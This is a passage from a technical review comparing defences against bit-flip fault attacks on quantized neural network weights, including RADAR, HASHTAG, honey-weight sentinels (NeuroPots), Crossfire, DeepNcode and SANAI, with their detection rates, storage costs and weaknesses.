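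In attacks of ten bit flips on ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 9.6 on average. It has no copy of the original weights, so it repairs a damaged group by setting every weight in the group to zero. This works fairly well because most weights are small, and the attacker has usually turned a small weight into a large one.

| Network | Group size | Clean accuracy | After ten flips | After zeroing | Added time | Stored signatures |
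|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% | 5.27% | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% | 1.83% | 5.6 KB |

With groups of 128, the accuracy of ResNet-18 recovered to 66.33%. The abstract's figure is above 69%, higher than any of the detailed results for ten flips. A standard cyclic redundancy check, which doesn't have the same weakness to opposite flips, would have added 9.7% to the running time of ResNet-18 and taken up 36.4 KB.

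Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) object in *DeepNcode* that an attacker could break RADAR with one extra fault in the stored signatures. Li and colleagues keep the signatures in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer can't reach, so the objection matters more for lasers and other physical attacks. It applies equally to the reference sums for honey weights.

### HASHTAG: one byte for each sensitive layer

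Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, reduce each layer they check to a single byte with a Pearson hash. The defender first makes a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value, the hash then takes in the layer's weights one byte at a time:

hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the next weight and ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. Because T never repeats a number, different inputs at any step give different outputs, so a change to one weight always alters the final hash. If two or more weights in a layer change, their effects cancel in about one in 256 cases, which leaves the hash unchanged.

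To save time, the defender hashes only the layers most likely to be attacked. Javaheripi and Koushanfar score each weight as (w · ∂L/∂w)², an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight's sign flipped, and rank layers by the average of their five highest scores. They ran ordinary progressive bit search 50 times on each of six networks. Checking one layer detected every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet. ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 needed two layers, ResNet-34 needed three and MobileNet-V2 needed five. The hashes never gave a false alarm.

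In ResNet-20, the search most often hit layers 1 and 7, which also had the highest scores. Those two layers contain between 1% and 2.6% of the weights, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. A passive check of about as many weights as NeuroPots monitors therefore caught every unaware attacker, without making the network easier to break. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that no single layer was hit by all three of their attacks on a ResNet-20, because checking two layers can catch every attack even if checking either one alone would not.

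This approach is weak against an attacker who avoids the checked layers. The threat model allows the attacker to know which layers are checked, but the experiments don't test an attacker who uses that knowledge. Honey neurons should be harder to avoid because they are spread over many layers and the attacker has to find them. The one-shot method leaves HASHTAG's score unchanged because the product of a weight and its gradient stays the same, so a defender combining the two methods would have to add the honey layers to the check by hand.

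Each checked layer takes 257 bytes of storage, nearly all for the table, which layers can share. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but this time comparison is less reliable because it uses added time as a percentage of inference time on different machines. ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds per run on their processor and about 3.3 seconds in the RADAR simulation, so the same delay would be a much smaller percentage of inference time on theirs. HASHTAG also checked only seven of the network's 21 layers in that comparison.

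### How NeuroPots compared itself with other detectors

Liu and colleagues compared honey weights with two earlier detectors. Weight encoding detection (WED) picks weights from a few sensitive layers and trains a tiny neural network to turn them into a secret code, which changes if the weights do. DeepAttest hides a fingerprint in a model's weights so that a device can confirm it is running an approved model.

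DeepAttest normally chooses its weights at random, so it would miss nearly all attacks that change only a few weights. Liu and colleagues therefore gave it WED's method of choosing sensitive weights. This made it a stronger baseline, but the results are for a hybrid, not DeepAttest as published. Honey weights had a better detection rate than both baselines and took much less time (90 to 100 times less on AlexNet).

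Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that WED detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 and all attacks on ResNet-34 and MobileNet. Its larger problem was false alarms, with rates of 12%, 4% and 6% on the three networks, respectively.

Liu and colleagues cite RADAR and HASHTAG but leave both out of the comparison. They say that checking every weight takes a lot of computation, but the published figures don't clearly support this for small networks. On ResNet-20, the honey-weight check added 9.7% to inference time and RADAR added 5.27%. Although these figures come from different hardware and don't show that RADAR is faster, they suggest that checking 1.4% of the weights saves much less than 98.6% of the time a full check takes.

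### Crossfire: honey neurons with a full check behind them

The two approaches can work together, as in Crossfire, the defence that Kummer and colleagues built for graph neural networks. These networks process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Preparing a network takes four steps:

1. **Prune.** The defender sets the smallest 75% of weights to zero. Attackers tend to flip the top bits of weights near zero, so many flips should land in weights whose correct value is exactly zero and which the defender can repair without a copy.
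2. **Choose honey neurons.** The defender runs ten unlabelled examples through the network, treats its own predictions as labels, and adds up the sizes of the gradients for each neuron. The neurons with the largest totals become honey neurons.
3. **Scale them.** Each honey neuron in a layer gets its own factor, between 1 for the smallest gradient total and γ · 1.1ˡ for the largest, where l is the layer number. Deeper layers therefore get larger factors.
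4. **Store references.** After quantizing again, the defender saves a copy of the honey weights and computes hashes with Blake2b, a standard cryptographic function. There is a 4-byte hash for each layer and a 2-byte hash for the sum of each row and each column of its weight matrix.

While the network runs, the defender checks only the layer hashes. If one doesn't match, the row and column hashes narrow down the location. A single flip at row 3, column 10 changes one row hash and one column hash. A second flip at row 8, column 25 leaves four suspect weights, two of them undamaged. The number of suspects can grow with the square of the number of flips in a layer, which makes exact repair harder as an attack goes on.

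The defender restores suspect honey weights from the copy and checks other suspect weights for values outside the layer's original range. Suppose a layer's codes ran from −50 to 60 and an attacker turned a 6 into −122 by flipping its top bit. Clearing that bit restores the 6. If this doesn't work, the defender sets the weight to zero. Finally, the defender uses the layer hash to check whether the layer matches its original state.

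As described, the bit-level step can only clear bits, so it can't restore a negative weight whose top bit the attacker has changed from 1 to 0. Such a flip turns a code of −7 into 121, and clearing the next bit gives 57, which is in range but wrong. In the RADAR tests, about 90% of the flips in ResNet-18 were from 1 to 0. Pruning reduces the problem, because flipping the top bit of a zero weight always changes a 0 to a 1.

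### The main outside test of NeuroPots

Kummer and colleagues compared Crossfire with versions of NeuroPots and RADAR that they adapted to the same graph networks. They attacked five-layer, 8-bit networks trained on six sets of molecules, using between 5 and 55 bit flips. They tuned the number of honey neurons and γ for both NeuroPots and Crossfire. For RADAR, they used groups of 16 and the signature size recommended in its paper.

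Half of the 2,160 runs used ordinary progressive bit search. The other half used an attack specific to graph networks. This attack picks two batches of graphs for which the network produces very different outputs, then flips bits to make those outputs as similar as possible. The damaged network's outputs then depend little on the structure of the graphs.

All three defences detected nearly every attack, but they differed in how many of the flips they detected and how often they restored every weight to its original value. The table averages the published results over the six data sets and all attack lengths.

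| Defence | Ordinary search: flips noticed | Ordinary search: fully restored | Graph attack: flips noticed | Graph attack: fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPots | 79% | 39% | 46% | 9% |
| RADAR | 93% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Crossfire | 96% | 59% | 96% | 31% |

Against ordinary search, the honey weights trapped about as many flips as in the original experiments on image networks. This is good evidence that they work on another kind of network and when another team tests them. Against the graph attack, they trapped fewer than half. That attack also follows gradients, so honey weights should still reach its shortlist. But a flip that sends a large error into the next layer doesn't necessarily make two outputs more alike, and the attacker may have rejected such flips in the trial stage.

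After 15 flips by the graph attack, Crossfire fully restored 41% of networks and NeuroPots 5%. The run counts imply 60 networks for each defence at each attack length, so these percentages correspond to about 25 and three networks. NeuroPots does poorly because it can fully restore a network only if every flip lands in a honey weight. If honey weights trapped each flip independently with probability 0.79, they would trap all 15 about 3% of the time.

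On two of the six data sets, NeuroPots restored more networks than Crossfire after ordinary search, 35% compared with 30% on one and 52% compared with 43% on the other. RADAR could never restore a network fully because it zeroes whole groups of weights, but its repaired networks often predicted almost as well as before the attack.

Kummer and colleagues found no significant added vulnerability from Crossfire only because they used a strict threshold of 0.001. Their p-value of 0.005 would have been significant at the usual thresholds of 0.05 or 0.01. A strict threshold guards against falsely claiming an improvement, but it also makes it easier to conclude that a defence does no harm. The result is better read as a sign that Crossfire does add some vulnerability. The comparison also included only unaware attackers, so it doesn't show how well Crossfire's honey neurons are hidden.

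### Codes that store the check inside the weights

Some newer defences need no separate reference values. DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, stores each weight as a longer codeword, and any two valid codewords differ in at least three bits. One or two bit flips in any codeword therefore always make it invalid.

They also give the most distant codewords to pairs of values that differ only in the top bit, which was involved in about 80% of the changes that attacks made to 8-bit weights. For example, changing a 4-bit weight from 5 to −3 normally takes one bit flip, but it takes seven in their seven-bit code.

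An attacker needed up to 12.4 times as many bit flips to break 8-bit networks protected in this way. An attacker who can flip only one bit per memory page could hardly ever turn one valid weight into another. This protection increases the memory needed for the weights by 50% to 125%, compared with about 1% for a copy of the honey weights. Velčický and colleagues assume that the decoding program is safe because embedded devices usually keep programs in flash memory. On a server, program code is in DRAM, where attacks like FrameFlip can change it.

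*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra memory by hiding error-correcting data in the weights themselves. The method finds the sensitive layers by flipping random bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. An error-correcting code then protects the top few bits of each weight in those layers. The correction data is stored in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes do little harm. A secret key determines how to read the correction data and which weights share a codeword.

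The key matters because progressive bit search concentrates its flips. In one test, 500 flips reduced a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to 10.1% accuracy. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 22 codewords received more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the key scattered the same weights across codewords, no codeword received more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

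In language models, each codeword covers 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. Flipping only sign bits causes at most 12 errors in a codeword, one per weight, so the code can correct any number of these flips in the protected layers. Against one attack, it corrected about a million sign flips in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

But SANAI doesn't protect every weight either. The correction data must fit in the spare bits, which limits full protection to about 48% of a model, and in the tests against progressive bit search SANAI protected only 10%. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 500 flips left accuracy at 1.5%. The code corrected every error in the weights it covered, but too many flips had landed in unprotected weights. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked the layers of language models by the size of their weights, they missed the small attention matrices that attackers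 target, and the models collapsed as if they had no defence.

The same work includes a hardware checker that covers every weight. It treats 16 weights as a block and replaces the lowest bit of 14 of them with check data for the upper seven bits of all 16. The checker tests each block as the weights travel to the processor, using no extra memory and adding no delay. It catches any single-bit flip in the upper seven bits of a block's weights and adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator design. This is probably the strongest current argument against sentinels for someone designing a new chip, but it doesn't help anyone using existing GPUs.

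### Moving the weights

A defender can also make it hard for the attacker to hit the intended bit. Velčický and colleagues describe DNN-Defender, which swaps data inside the memory chip and makes a targeted attack no more effective than a random one. ObfusBFA is meant to do something similar by randomizing the memory layout and adding dummy operations.

A honeypot is less effective against fault methods that can't reliably hit a chosen weight. If an attacker aims at a honey weight but the flip lands at a random location, the chance of an alarm falls to the fraction of the model's weights that are honey weights. A full check is unaffected because it covers every weight.

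### Sentinels and full checks on one network

ResNet-20 is small enough to work through in full, with 268,336 one-byte weights in 20 layers. In the table, a hash means a 4-byte value for each layer, except in the Crossfire row, which uses Crossfire's row and column hashes on the same network. The detection columns assume that the attacker flips a single bit and isn't drawn to the honey neurons.

| Method | Weights checked | Stored reference data | Top-bit flip in a random weight | Flip of a random bit | Exact repair |
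|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey weights | 3,744 | 3.7 KB | 1.4% | 1.4% | honey weights |
| RADAR, groups of 8 | 268,336 | 8.2 KB | 100% | about 25% | none |
| Layer hashes | 268,336 | 80 bytes | almost 100% | almost 100% | none |
| Honey weights and layer hashes | 268,336 | 3.8 KB | almost 100% | almost 100% | honey weights |
| Crossfire | 268,336 | about 17 KB | almost 100% | almost 100% | honey weights, and some others |
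| Full copy | 268,336 | 268 KB | 100% | 100% | all weights |

Honey weights do far better than the table suggests against an attacker who doesn't know about them. A DeepHammer attack of this kind on the protected network takes about five flips. At the average trapping rate of 72.3%, the honey weights would miss 1.4 of them. RADAR, which detected 97.5% of flips in its own tests on this network, would miss about 0.1.

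The honey-weight check also reads more memory than the 3,744 bytes the honey weights occupy. A CPU typically fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, and a nine-byte filter overlaps 1.125 blocks on average. Fetching all 416 honey filters therefore moves up to 30 KB, or 11% of the model. Checking them with an artificial input could read all 37 KB of the ten honey layers, unless the hardware skips multiplications by zero. Storing the honey weights together would reduce the amount of memory read, but they would then trap fewer flips from an attacker limited to one flip per memory page.

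Adding layer hashes to honey weights takes 80 more bytes of reference data. After a repair, the defender can use the hashes to check whether the rest of the network is intact or needs to be reloaded, which honey weights alone can't establish. The defender doesn't have to compute the hashes at every inference. ResNet-20 takes 1.13 milliseconds per run, so hashing the whole network once a second adds an average of about 300 bytes of reading to each run.

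For a network this small, though, a full copy is the better choice if the protected memory can hold 268 KB. It repairs every weight exactly, without the loss of accuracy and added weakness that honey neurons bring. The combination makes more sense for a large model, where a full copy won't fit in protected memory and reloading takes time.

To deal with CoarseHammer, all these methods also need to check the biases, which a check of the 8-bit weights would leave out. If ResNet-20 keeps one 32-bit bias for each feature map and output class, it has 698 biases, and copying and comparing them takes another 2.8 KB.
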